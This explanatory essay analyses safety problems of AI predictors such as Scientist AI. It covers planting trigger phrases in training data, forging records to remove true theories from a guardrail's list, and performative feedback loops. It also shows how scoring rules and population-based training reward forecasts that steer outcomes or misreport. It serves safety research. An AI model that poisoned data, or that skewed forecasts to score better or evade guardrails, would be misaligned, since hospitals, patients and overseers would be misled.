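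A human adversary can promote a malign hypothesis that involves no other universe. Suppose the vendor wants a predictor to treat pump updates as always safe if their release notes contain a certain phrase. Describing this rule takes, say, 40 more bits than describing the ordinary hypothesis, under which the phrase is irrelevant and 90% of updates are safe. Each planted record of a safe update with the phrase is 1/0.9 times as probable under the vendor's rule as under the ordinary one, which offsets 0.152 of those bits. After about 264 such records, the two hypotheses have equal weight. The size of the rest of the dataset doesn't change this number, provided that no other record contains the phrase. Experimenters have planted triggers of this kind in language models.

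### Modelling a malicious agent without being one

Bengio and colleagues distinguish predicting what agents do from being an agent. An honest predictor can model other people's plans and deceptions without planning or deceiving anyone itself. For example, it can give a high posterior probability to "this vendor lies about its tests" without lying.

This is a good reply when the malicious agent is part of the world that a hypothesis describes. In Christiano's argument, the agent also decides what the hypothesis predicts. If such a hypothesis had 99% of the posterior probability, a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would report the number the agent had chosen. The predictor would still be honest in the paper's sense and have no goals.

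The Scientist AI design may make these hypotheses less competitive. Its hypotheses are causal models of facts about the world, so they have to do more than reproduce a stream of data. Kosoy's second condition therefore holds only partly. A model in which simulators interfere with the pumps would have to include the simulators among its causes, where an auditor might notice them. The vendor's rule about release notes is harder to catch because it looks like an ordinary, if surprising, regularity.

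### Asking for text from the future

Hubinger and colleagues consider malign agents in our own world. They treat a prompt as a condition, so the predictor has to infer which states of the world would make that text likely and what other text would then exist. For example, a user could give it evidence that a researcher has started a project and ask for the paper that appears years later. The predictor has to model what happens in those years, and if it assigns high probability to malign AI systems writing such papers by then, it will predict what one of them would write.

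A small calculation shows how much riskier an extraordinary request is than a modest one. Suppose a malign AI would produce an extraordinary paper with a probability of 50% and human researchers with a probability of 1%. For a modest paper, the figures are 90% and 60%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the predicted author is a malign AI:

| Prior chance that a malign AI is the author | Extraordinary paper | Modest paper |
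|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 14% |
| 1% | 34% | 1.5% |

Hubinger and colleagues propose choosing conditions that lead the model to predict humans. Users can ask for text from the past or the near future, add evidence of a human author, or describe a world where advanced AI is less likely, perhaps because research has stopped. These conditions move the calculation down a row in the table. Users can also split a project into smaller requests that a person could plausibly complete, which moves it to the right-hand column. Hubinger and colleagues consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of language models, but they do not extend this claim to much more powerful systems.

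The remedies are only as reliable as the evidence they condition on. Users can condition such a model on a newspaper report that AI research has stopped, but not on the fact itself, and a malign AI could have written the report. Strange combinations of conditions also make strange explanations more likely. If the conditions include a report that AI research ended twenty years ago and a brilliant new paper on AI, the most likely explanation may be that one of the two documents is fake. An adversary can make this worse by planting machine-written texts with human names and early dates, which makes names and dates weaker evidence of a human author. Scientist AI is meant to let users condition on the fact that AI research has stopped, but it still has to learn from records what such a world would look like.

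### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Another approach is to limit what malign hypotheses can do, even if the posterior contains them. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda designed an imitator that learns to act like a human demonstrator and hands control back to the demonstrator when its leading hypotheses disagree.

The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least β times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. It then gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

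Suppose it is learning from the technician who reviews pump updates:

| Model of the technician | Posterior weight | Approves | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 90% |

With β at 5%, the imitator keeps all three models. It has a 10% chance of approving the update, a 10% chance of blocking it, and an 80% chance of asking the technician. With β at 15%, it drops model C and has only a 10% chance of asking.

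As long as the true model stays on the list, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real technician would. Even a malign model with most of the weight can't make the imitator approve a dangerous update that the technician would certainly block. When the models disagree, the imitator asks the technician, and the answer reduces the weight of the models that were wrong. The paper proves that these questions become rare, although the bound on their number grows as β shrinks.

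*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same idea to guardrails. Its guardrail uses the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory, rather than the average over theories. Suppose the risk of an update is 0.1% under a theory with 94% of the weight, 0.5% under a second with 5%, and 30% under a third with 1%. The average is 0.42%, so the hospital's usual rule would approve the update. With β at 0.5%, the third theory counts as plausible, so the guardrail's estimate is 30% and it blocks the update.

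The bound concerns the true probability of harm, whereas Theorem 5.26 in the Scientist AI safety case measures danger by the posterior. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. If the data come from that theory, the chance that its posterior weight ever falls below β is at most β/w. This is because the reciprocal of the posterior weight cannot increase on average as data come in, so it is unlikely ever to become very large. If w is 0.1% and β is 0.001%, the true theory has at least a 99% chance of staying on the list forever. As long as it stays, the highest estimate on the list is never below the true risk.

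For independent records, the paper also gives a bound that needs no list. The bound uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the most weight, another theory can have the largest product only if it predicts at least as much harm as the true one, so the guardrail does not underestimate the harm.

A smaller w requires a smaller β, which lengthens the list of theories. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior weight is about 10^−301, and the same 99% guarantee requires a β of about 10^−303. The list would then start out with an enormous number of theories, some of which would predict harm from almost anything.

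### Removing the truth from the list

These guarantees fail if the true theory loses too much weight, which poisoned records can cause. Take the sterilization process from the previous section, with a 20% prior chance of being dangerous and sources that are three times as likely to report "safe" when it is safe as when it is dangerous. Suppose the process is dangerous and the predictor treats all sources as independent. Six forged "safe" reports push the probability of danger below 0.1%, so a guardrail with β at 0.1% drops the danger from its list. Making β a thousand times smaller only raises the number of forged reports needed from six to twelve, and it could cause many unnecessary blocks at the hospital.

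The bound is still mathematically correct. It requires the true theory to describe how all the data arose, and here that theory is "the process is dangerous and somebody forged the reports". If the prior includes a 1% chance of a campaign that forges only "safe" reports, this theory starts with a weight of 0.2%, which rises to 0.7% after ten unanimous reports. The ordinary guardrail, which averages over theories, would then approve the process, but a guardrail that uses the worst plausible theory with β at 0.1% would block it. Taking the worst case therefore gives protection against forgers the prior already allows for.

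The same guardrail would also block many safe products. If the prior allows for a campaign that imitates honest disagreement, the probability of danger never falls below the 0.25% calculated earlier, no matter how many honest reports come in. With β at 0.1%, the danger therefore stays on the list.

If a campaign takes 20 extra bits to describe, the true theory starts with a weight of about one in five million, and β must be even lower to guarantee that the guardrail keeps it. But with β that low, the guardrail would also have to include other theories of hidden danger that fit the records and are about as complicated, and it would block the process if even one of them put the risk above 1%.

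## When predictions change the data used for later training

Once a predictor is in use, people act on its forecasts, and the results can enter the data used to train its successor. An adversary can exploit this loop by changing how the world responds to each forecast, or how that response is recorded, without touching the original dataset.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give present-day examples in *Performative Prediction* (2023). When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it.

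In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to Morgenstern in a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon replied in one on elections. They asked whether a forecast can still be correct after it is published. An election forecast, for example, can draw voters to the likely winner or to the underdog. Let R(p) be the true probability of an event after someone announces the forecast p. R is the reaction function, and a forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p.

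A self-consistent forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so R(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1. It must therefore equal zero at some p from 0 to 1.

This argument doesn't show how to find a self-consistent forecast, and there may be several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. In that example, if the newspaper published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run would match the forecast.

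Continuity also fails when somebody acts on a threshold. Suppose the hospital asks how likely its pumps are to injure a patient next month, and installs an update only if the answer is below 1%. The risk is 3% with the update and zero without it. Any forecast below 1% makes the risk 3%, and any forecast of 1% or more makes it zero, so no forecast can be correct. The hospital could instead ask what the risk would be *if* it installed the update. The answer would no longer depend on the hospital's own decision, but it would still depend on how the vendor and other hospitals react to the forecast.

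### Retraining on the effects of earlier forecasts

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning by asking what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its previous version helped produce.

Take forecasts of a drug shortage. Hospitals that expect a shortage stockpile the drug, which makes a shortage more likely. Suppose the true probability after forecast p is

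R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

Developers announce a forecast p in many regions, record how often shortages follow, and retrain on the new records by minimizing squared error. The forecast that minimizes this error is the observed frequency, so the next forecast is 0.3 + 0.5p. Starting from 0%, the forecasts are 30%, 45%, 52.5% and 56.3%. Starting from 100%, they are 80%, 70%, 65% and 62.5%. The distance to 60%, the only self-consistent forecast, halves each time, so retraining converges to it from any starting point.

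The general theory replaces the reaction function with a distribution map, which assigns to each possible model the distribution of data that would result from deploying it. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining a stable model leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

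ε × β / γ < 1.

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model.
- The smoothness constant, β, limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when the data change.
- The strong convexity constant, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. A sharply curved loss keeps its minimum from moving far when the data shift.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the drug example, ε is 0.5 and squared error makes β and γ both 2, which gives the factor of one half.

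If the reaction is steeper, the forecasts don't converge. In the table, 60% remains a self-consistent forecast, but the slope of the reaction varies, and probabilities are cut off at 0% and 100%. The slope could be negative if regulators release emergency stocks whenever a shortage looks likely.

| Round | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1.5 | Slope −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 65% | 75% | 45% |
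| 2 | 62.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 93.8% | 26.3% |
| 4 | 60.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 60.3% | 100% | 0% |

With a slope of 1.5, the forecast moves away from 60% until shortages are certain. If it had started just below 60%, it would have fallen to zero. With a slope of −1.5, it overshoots by more each time and ends up alternating between 0% and 100%. The hospital's threshold also makes the forecast alternate. A forecast of zero leads to a recorded risk of 3%, which becomes the next forecast and leads to a recorded risk of zero. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act on thresholds.

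Perdomo and colleagues also show that a weak reaction is not enough without the other two conditions. If the loss is a straight line, retraining can jump back and forth forever, however low the sensitivity is. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem gives no direct guarantee for a language model.

A stable model need not have the lowest possible error, because a different model would produce different data. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest error when each model is scored on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast for heads is 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% raises the true chance only to 77%, but its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because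 the outcome is easier to predict. In the drug example, a predictor that minimized its error in this way would forecast a 100% chance of a shortage, although shortages would then occur only 80% of the time.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish two ways to reduce error. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means changing the data so that they are easier to predict. Each round of retraining involves only learning, but the model's forecasts still change the data. They compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data such a model receives never provide evidence against it.

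### When an adversary controls the reaction

If the probability of a shortage is a + bp when the forecast is p, repeated retraining settles on a forecast of a/(1 − b), provided b is between −1 and 1. A supplier who profits from stockpiling can exploit this by holding back enough deliveries to make a shortage ten percentage points more likely at every forecast. With b = 0.5, this raises a from 0.3 to 0.4 and the settled forecast from 60% to 80%. The feedback loop doubles the effect of the interference, and with b = 0.9 it would multiply the effect by ten.

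The 80% forecast is at least correct, because shortages do become that common. A vendor who manipulates only the records can make retraining settle on a wrong forecast. Suppose a pump update injures a patient in 2% of installations, at hospitals that install it whatever the forecast says. The vendor persuades some of them to reclassify injuries as unrelated to the pump, and tries harder when the published risk is higher. If the recorded injury rate is 1.2% minus half the published figure, retraining on the latest records moves the forecast from 2% to 0.2%, 1.1%, 0.65% and 0.88%, and it eventually settles at 0.8%. The forecast then matches the records exactly, so checking it against them would reveal no error. It is also below the hospital's 1% threshold, although the true risk is still 2%.

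How long the adversary must keep forging data depends on how people react to the forecast. In the original drug example, a single batch of forged records moves the forecast by 20 points, but almost all of that effect is gone after five rounds of honest retraining. In the bank example, the forgers only need to push the forecast from 10% to just above 60% once. Honest retraining then raises it to 90%, and a real run on the bank becomes likely.

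Perdomo and colleagues treat a milder kind of manipulation, in which people change how they look to a model. Their simulated loan applicants adjust features such as the number of open credit lines to lower their predicted risk of default, without becoming any less likely to default. Each applicant weighs a better score against the difficulty of the change, so the data respond more strongly to changes in the model when features are easier to manipulate. If this response is weak enough, retraining converges to a classifier whose loss is close to that of the best classifier a bank could choose if it foresaw the manipulation. This is encouraging where evidence is hard to change, as with physical tests that an independent laboratory supervises. The condition is most likely to fail where the data are easiest to manipulate, as with test reports that are easy to embellish.

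The sample can also react to predictions differently from the rest of the population. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) considers a worst case in which the population reacts in ways that make the predictions false, while the sample makes them look accurate by fulfilling them. A vendor could create a similar situation by giving extra support to the few hospitals that supply follow-up data, so that their results match the forecast while patients elsewhere do worse.

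### Newer results on finding and trusting stable forecasts

The 1954 papers proved that correct public forecasts exist but not that anyone could find them efficiently. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if the reaction to them is discontinuous. The algorithm doesn't need to know the reaction function. It chooses its forecasts partly at random and observes what happens after each one. Its error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations.

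Perdomo also shows that calibration guarantees little. Suppose that announcing a probability makes it the true probability. A predictor that always announces 50% is then perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, which are as random as coin tosses. Always announcing 100% would be just as well calibrated and never wrong. Calibration is no basis for choosing between the two forecasts, though the people affected may care a great deal which one comes true.

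*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that ordinary retraining doesn't always require mild reactions to converge. It can converge despite strong ones if the data contain even a small stable signal and developers suitably normalize or regularize the model, for instance by penalizing large weights. This would help prevent runaway forecasts, but a stable forecast can still be wrong, as the 0.8% figure for the pumps was.

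*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies whether a predictor can put reliable error ranges around its forecasts once retraining has settled. The same number determines both how fast retraining converges and whether this is possible. An adversary who makes the data react more strongly to predictions can therefore damage the error ranges as well as the forecasts, and a cautious guardrail needs those ranges to decide when to abstain.

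### Which training methods learn to shift their own data

In all these examples the predictor only fits the latest records, and any steering comes from other people. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether training can also produce a learner that shifts its data to score better. An incentive to do this is present whenever shifting the data would improve the score, but they call it revealed only if the training method would lead a learner to act on it.

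In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness at the next step. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later. A learner trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts it to reduce its current error, did not learn to do this.

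The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. Learners that had made their own future easier to predict scored well and were copied, even though the measure of success stayed the same. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

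In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the learner's objective to count only the current round, so it should always defect. Basic training produced defectors, but population-based training often produced cooperators. This happened even when selection was based on a single round, probably because a learner that cooperates in one round usually cooperated in the round before and is receiving the benefit.

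Even without a population of learners to select between, a standard method called Q-learning produced mostly cooperative behavior in 10 of 30 runs. The researchers had to prepare the starting conditions to get this result. Without that preparation, the learner always ended up defecting.

They then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased interest in its topic and could attract or drive away users. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak learners can't exploit the incentive.

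To reduce the unwanted behavior, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that the benefit of a shift goes to a different learner. In both tests, this reduced the behavior to nearly the level seen with basic training, though up to 20% of moves were still cooperative in one setting with a small population. On the simulated news site, context swapping did not significantly change the shift. The researchers think it doesn't suit that setting because the copies diverge and need different predictions.

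These are toy systems, and the environments were built to reward shifting. But the experiments show that a training step that is safe on its own can become unsafe when somebody selects among its results.

### From one Scientist AI to the next

Within one training run, the fixed dataset and consequence-invariance prevent predictions from changing the data used for later training. The posterior also doesn't have to be self-consistent, because Bengio and colleagues treat the announcement of each prediction as an outside intervention whose effects the predictor can estimate.

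When the surrounding software decides what to announce, it looks for a self-consistent number, meaning one the predictor would still give after taking the announcement into account. If there are several, the software chooses among them by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, it can choose the number with the smallest gap between the announcement and the prediction that takes it into account.

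In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) worries that a capable system could exploit any rule for choosing among several answers, and proposes announcing a range fixed by a mathematical rule instead. For simple questions, under a mild assumption, the range runs from the probability without any forecast to the self-consistent value that repeated questioning would reach. If the chance of a drug shortage were 40% with no forecast, and repeated questioning led to 60%, the answer would be 40% to 60%. The predictor no longer chooses the answer, but a supplier who controls the reaction to the forecast can still move the range.

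Between training runs, predictions can affect later training because their observed consequences may be added to the old records in the next dataset. In the drug example, a simple predictor that pooled all rounds equally would no longer swing between extremes, because each new round would count for less. If the slope were above 1, its predictions would still move away from 60%, but more slowly.

Scientist AI should do better than this, because its records can include the forecast that preceded each outcome. From enough varied forecasts, it could learn the reaction function and forecast 60% directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. However, if past forecasts for the pumps are all close to 0.8%, they provide little information about how the vendor would respond to a different one. The design also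 assumes that the mechanisms behind future events already operated in past ones. A vendor may behave well until a particular forecast makes cheating worthwhile, in which case the records would contain no earlier examples of cheating.

Theorem 5.26 concerns a single run, so it doesn't cover this loop. If the vendor's reclassified injuries are recorded in the next dataset as accurate measurements, a perfectly trained successor will reproduce the error.

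Developers may also keep the designs that did well in deployment. The paper's introduction rules out letting deployment outcomes influence which future predictors they select, but its formal requirement applies only within a training process. A company might compare several network designs or contextualizers by how accurate their forecasts proved in hospitals, then build the next generation from the most accurate one. This would be a manual version of population-based training. A design whose forecasts made outcomes more predictable would have an advantage, even if every training run was consequence-invariant.

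This selection would probably be weak at first. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the effect needed large populations and frequent selection, whereas a developer might compare a handful of designs once a year. The selection would grow stronger if companies automated the search for better designs. An adversary could also influence it directly by making outcomes match the forecasts of whichever design is easiest to fool. Developers could adapt context swapping by scoring each design only on outcomes at hospitals that had received another design's forecasts. A vendor active at all of those hospitals could still distort the comparison.

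## Whether scoring rules keep a predictor honest when its answer matters

Accuracy scores such as squared error (the Brier score) stop rewarding honesty once a forecast affects its own outcome, so it is risky to select predictors by the accuracy of their published forecasts. In the drug-shortage example, the best-scoring forecast is badly wrong.

### The best score in the drug example

The true probability of a shortage after forecast p is 0.3 + 0.5p, and 60% is the only self-consistent forecast. A shortage costs the forecaster (1 − p)², and no shortage costs p², so the expected loss is

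(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = 0.30 − 0.10p.

The expected loss keeps falling until p reaches 1, so a forecast of 100% gets the best score even though the probability of a shortage is then only 80%. This happens because the expected loss is the sum of the squared error of the forecast itself and the unpredictability of the outcome, which is R(1 − R) for an event with probability R.

| Forecast | True probability afterwards | Forecast error, squared | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
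|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty because the forecaster normally can't control how predictable the outcome is. Here a false forecast makes shortages more predictable, which improves the expected score by more than the error worsens it. Log loss has the same problem. Its penalty for false certainty has no limit, so the forecast with the best expected score drops to about 82%, but the probability of a shortage after that forecast is only 71%.

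The best-scoring forecast can also be very sensitive to what the predictor believes about hospitals. If the reaction function starts at a instead of 0.3, the expected Brier loss is a + (0.5 − 2a)p, which is lowest at a forecast of 100% when a is above 0.25 and at zero when a is below it. A supplier who plants records that lower the predictor's estimate of a from 0.26 to 0.24 would move the best-scoring forecast from 100% to zero. The same records would move the self-consistent forecast only from 52% to 48%.

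### How far the problem extends

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees an honest forecast when the forecast affects the outcome. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, the outcome can depend on the forecast in a way that makes this probability the only self-consistent forecast, while another forecast scores better. The proof starts with a case where announcing any probability makes it the true one. Every forecast is then accurate, but some score better because they make the outcome more predictable. If the outcome responds slightly less strongly to the forecast, only the chosen probability remains self-consistent, but the scores hardly change, so another forecast still does better.

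Such cases are also typical. If a forecaster moves its report slightly away from a self-consistent forecast, the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the change, while the outcome's predictability usually changes in direct proportion. A small enough misreport in the right direction therefore improves the score. The paper shows that, for a broad class of random smooth reaction functions, a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 is self-consistent with probability zero.

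Under the Brier score with two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true probability is at most the slope of the reaction times the report's distance from 50%. With a slope of 0.1, the gap is at most five percentage points, which is enough to defeat the hospital's guardrail. Suppose that warnings about a pump lead nurses to override it more often, so each extra point of announced risk adds a tenth of a point to the true risk, and that announcing 2% makes the true risk 2%. The honest forecast of 2% has an expected loss of 0.0196, while a forecast of zero has an expected loss of 0.0180. The best-scoring report is therefore zero, and an update with a true risk of 1.8% passes the guardrail.

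Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear reaction functions. They measured the Euclidean distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities. The average was 0.10, equivalent to overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven, and a quarter of the distances were above 0.138. These are toy models, and nobody knows how strongly real forecasts would influence events, but the errors were not confined to extreme reactions.

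For questions with two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes if the slope has a known limit, but the penalties become very uneven. With an exponential rule that keeps the error within one point for slopes up to 0.5, a small misreport is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect in some form, and warn that a model trained this way may predict poorly where the penalties are small. An error of one point is also as large as the hospital's whole threshold.

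Such a rule also favors some self-consistent forecasts over others. In the bank example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true, an exponential rule that is strictest at high probabilities gives the best score to roughly 90%. That rule would make the predictor almost perfectly honest but would also reward it for causing a run. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a limit that depends on how strongly people react.

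### Blocking the gradient

Developers can keep the scoring rule and change how training uses the score. In the drug example, when the forecast is 80%, the true probability is 70%. If training treats that 70% as fixed, the Brier loss has a slope of 0.2 with respect to the forecast, so the update lowers the forecast. If training also counts the forecast's effect on hospitals, that effect adds −0.3 to the slope, making it −0.1, and the update raises the forecast. A stop-gradient blocks this second contribution. With it, the updates are zero only when the forecast is 60%.

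Ordinary training on recorded outcomes already leads to self-consistent forecasts, because each outcome is a fixed label by the time the update happens. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some other methods do too, including no-regret learning, which compares a forecaster with rivals who face the same outcomes. If shortages occur 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 100% has an average loss of 0.20, while a rival who says 80% about the same outcomes has an average loss of 0.16. The first forecaster therefore has an average regret of 0.04 relative to the rival. Prediction markets also settle close to a self-consistent price if no trader is large enough to move the price much.

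The protection disappears if anything else selects for the final score. If developers train a network to estimate the score of each possible report and publish the report with the highest estimate, the forecast goes back to 100%. Experiments with population-based training by Krueger and colleagues suggest that a search over training settings has a similar effect if it keeps whichever predictor scored best. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that the problem could also appear through generalization. On historical data, where forecasts can't change anything, reporting one's beliefs and choosing the best-scoring report give the same answers, so training on that data can't determine which of the two a network has learned. The difference appears only after deployment.

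A stop-gradient does not protect against the tampering that misleads ordinary retraining. False records can still make the forecast wrong, and in the bank example, pushing the initial estimate above 60% still leads to a forecast of 90%.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which removes the answer's influence on the outcome in the cases that are scored. Perhaps one time in a hundred, a random device hides the oracle's answer from everyone. Developers score the oracle only in these cases, called erasures. An answer that nobody reads can't affect the outcome, so a proper scoring rule works as intended. The oracle has to answer before it can know whether an erasure will occur, so its best policy is always to give the probability the event would have if nobody read the answer.

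This suits warnings, which are meant to prevent what they predict. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want a self-defeating forecast. A hospital that asks how many injuries to expect if nobody intervenes gets a useful answer even though it then intervenes.

For other questions, the answer can be seriously misleading. If the chance of a drug shortage is 40% without a forecast, the oracle forecasts 40%, and hospitals that read this raise the chance to 50%. The pump update is a worse case. It raises the risk of injury from zero to 3%, and the hospital installs it only after a forecast below 1%. In an erasure, the hospital gets no forecast and keeps the old software, so the oracle correctly forecasts zero risk. When the hospital reads this forecast, it installs the update and exposes patients to a 3% risk.

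Armstrong and O'Rorke restrict the questions for this reason. An oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is erased. The hospital would likewise have to install some updates without seeing a forecast, preferably on spare pumps. With a 1% erasure rate, a thousand questions would produce only about ten scored answers.

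The method also requires that nobody ask a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased. Otherwise, the first oracle's best forecast would describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence that erasure was meant to remove. Two companies could cause this by accident if each ran its own oracle and hid answers at different times. If each independently hid 1% of its answers, both answers to the same question would be hidden only once in 10,000 questions on average.

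An adversary has an even better opportunity, because anyone waiting for a forecast can see when it's missing. A drug supplier could make extra deliveries wherever that happens, so that no shortage ever follows an erasure. The oracle would then learn to forecast zero, although the true probability of a shortage after a published forecast of zero is 30%. The supplier would have to interfere in only about ten of 1,000 cases, so contamination that looks negligible across the whole dataset can affect every record the oracle learns from.

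*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which erasures happen only in a planning world, the model the system uses to choose its answer. Users therefore always get a forecast, and no outcomes are wasted. But the system has to learn from other records what happens when nobody reads a forecast. If almost every past forecast was public, those records will be scarce, and a few planted ones could have a large influence.

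### Making predictors compete

If the hospital asks for a separate forecast for each possible action, its choice can't make a forecast false, but the predictor can still influence that choice. Hudson illustrates this with an example by Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single predictor solves the problem without building in the user's preferences. Adapted to the hospital, the example has treatment A working half the time and treatment B a quarter of the time. With honest forecasts, the hospital chooses A, and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.69. If the predictor says that A works only 20% of the time, the hospital chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. The false forecast is never tested, because nobody tries A.

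Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. When the hospital chooses a more predictable treatment, all the scores improve equally and the differences stay the same. A predictor can get ahead only by predicting the results of the chosen treatment more accurately than the others.

Suppose both predictors say 20% for A, and the hospital acts on the most favorable forecast it receives for each treatment. If one predictor switches to the honest 50%, the hospital chooses A, and that predictor's expected log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.92 for its rival. The shared lie is therefore unstable. Overstating B also fails, because an honest rival would score better on B once the hospital chose it. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the hospital takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and all predictors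 are honest about that action. Among rules that treat all predictors, actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this.

Competition also helps with the drug forecast, where there is no single decision-maker. If hospitals react to the average of two forecasts, and each predictor's score is its Brier score minus the other's, then when both forecast 100%, either can gain by changing its forecast. If one switches to 80%, the true probability falls to 75%, and its squared forecast error is 0.0025, compared with 0.0625 for the other. When both forecast 60%, neither can gain by changing.

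Hudson tested the method in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately included the effect of forecasts on the user's choice. Without competition, forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but accuracy across all actions eventually fell sharply and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both measures of accuracy and the user's results improved. In a second experiment, competition between two slightly different versions of a network removed manipulation that the network had already learned, faster and more completely than blocking the gradient did.

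The theory assumes that every predictor knows the same true probabilities, a strong assumption when someone has tampered with the data. If the vendor's forged test reports convince both predictors that the update has a 0.7% risk, neither expects to gain by disagreeing. If the reports mislead only one predictor, acting on the most favorable forecast is dangerous. If one predictor forecasts 0.7% and the other 10%, the hospital would act on the 0.7% forecast and install the update. The misled predictor would lose points only after patients were injured. Hudson also proves a version for two predictors in which the user averages the forecasts. The average here is 5.4%, so the hospital would block the update.

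The guarantee is weaker for actions that nobody takes. A predictor that falsely calls a competitor's product dangerous loses no score if the hospital never buys the product. A rival predictor can improve its score by exposing a very large lie, but only if it has better information. Occasionally choosing other actions at random strengthens the incentive for honesty, and Hudson shows that the user can leave out actions that would be unacceptable even at a low probability. However, if records make a safe product look unacceptable, the user would leave it out of these random tests too.

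### Treating a released forecast as an intervention

The Scientist AI design doesn't score published forecasts at all. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to estimate what would happen if the surrounding software released a particular number, and no training signal may flow back through that release. In symbols, a self-consistent number q satisfies

q = Q(shortage | do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" marks the release as an intervention.

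Without this marking, the predictor could confuse the effect of a forecast with the reasons for it. If past forecasters announced 80% mainly when a drug factory had closed, then an announcement of 80% is evidence of a closure, but setting the forecast to 80% doesn't close a factory. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that an intervention change only the predictor's estimates of future events, not of past ones. In the drug example, the predictor should put the chance of a shortage at 50% if the released forecast is 40%, and at 60% if the released forecast is 60%. Training gives it no incentive to answer 100%, because training doesn't depend on how predictable shortages become.

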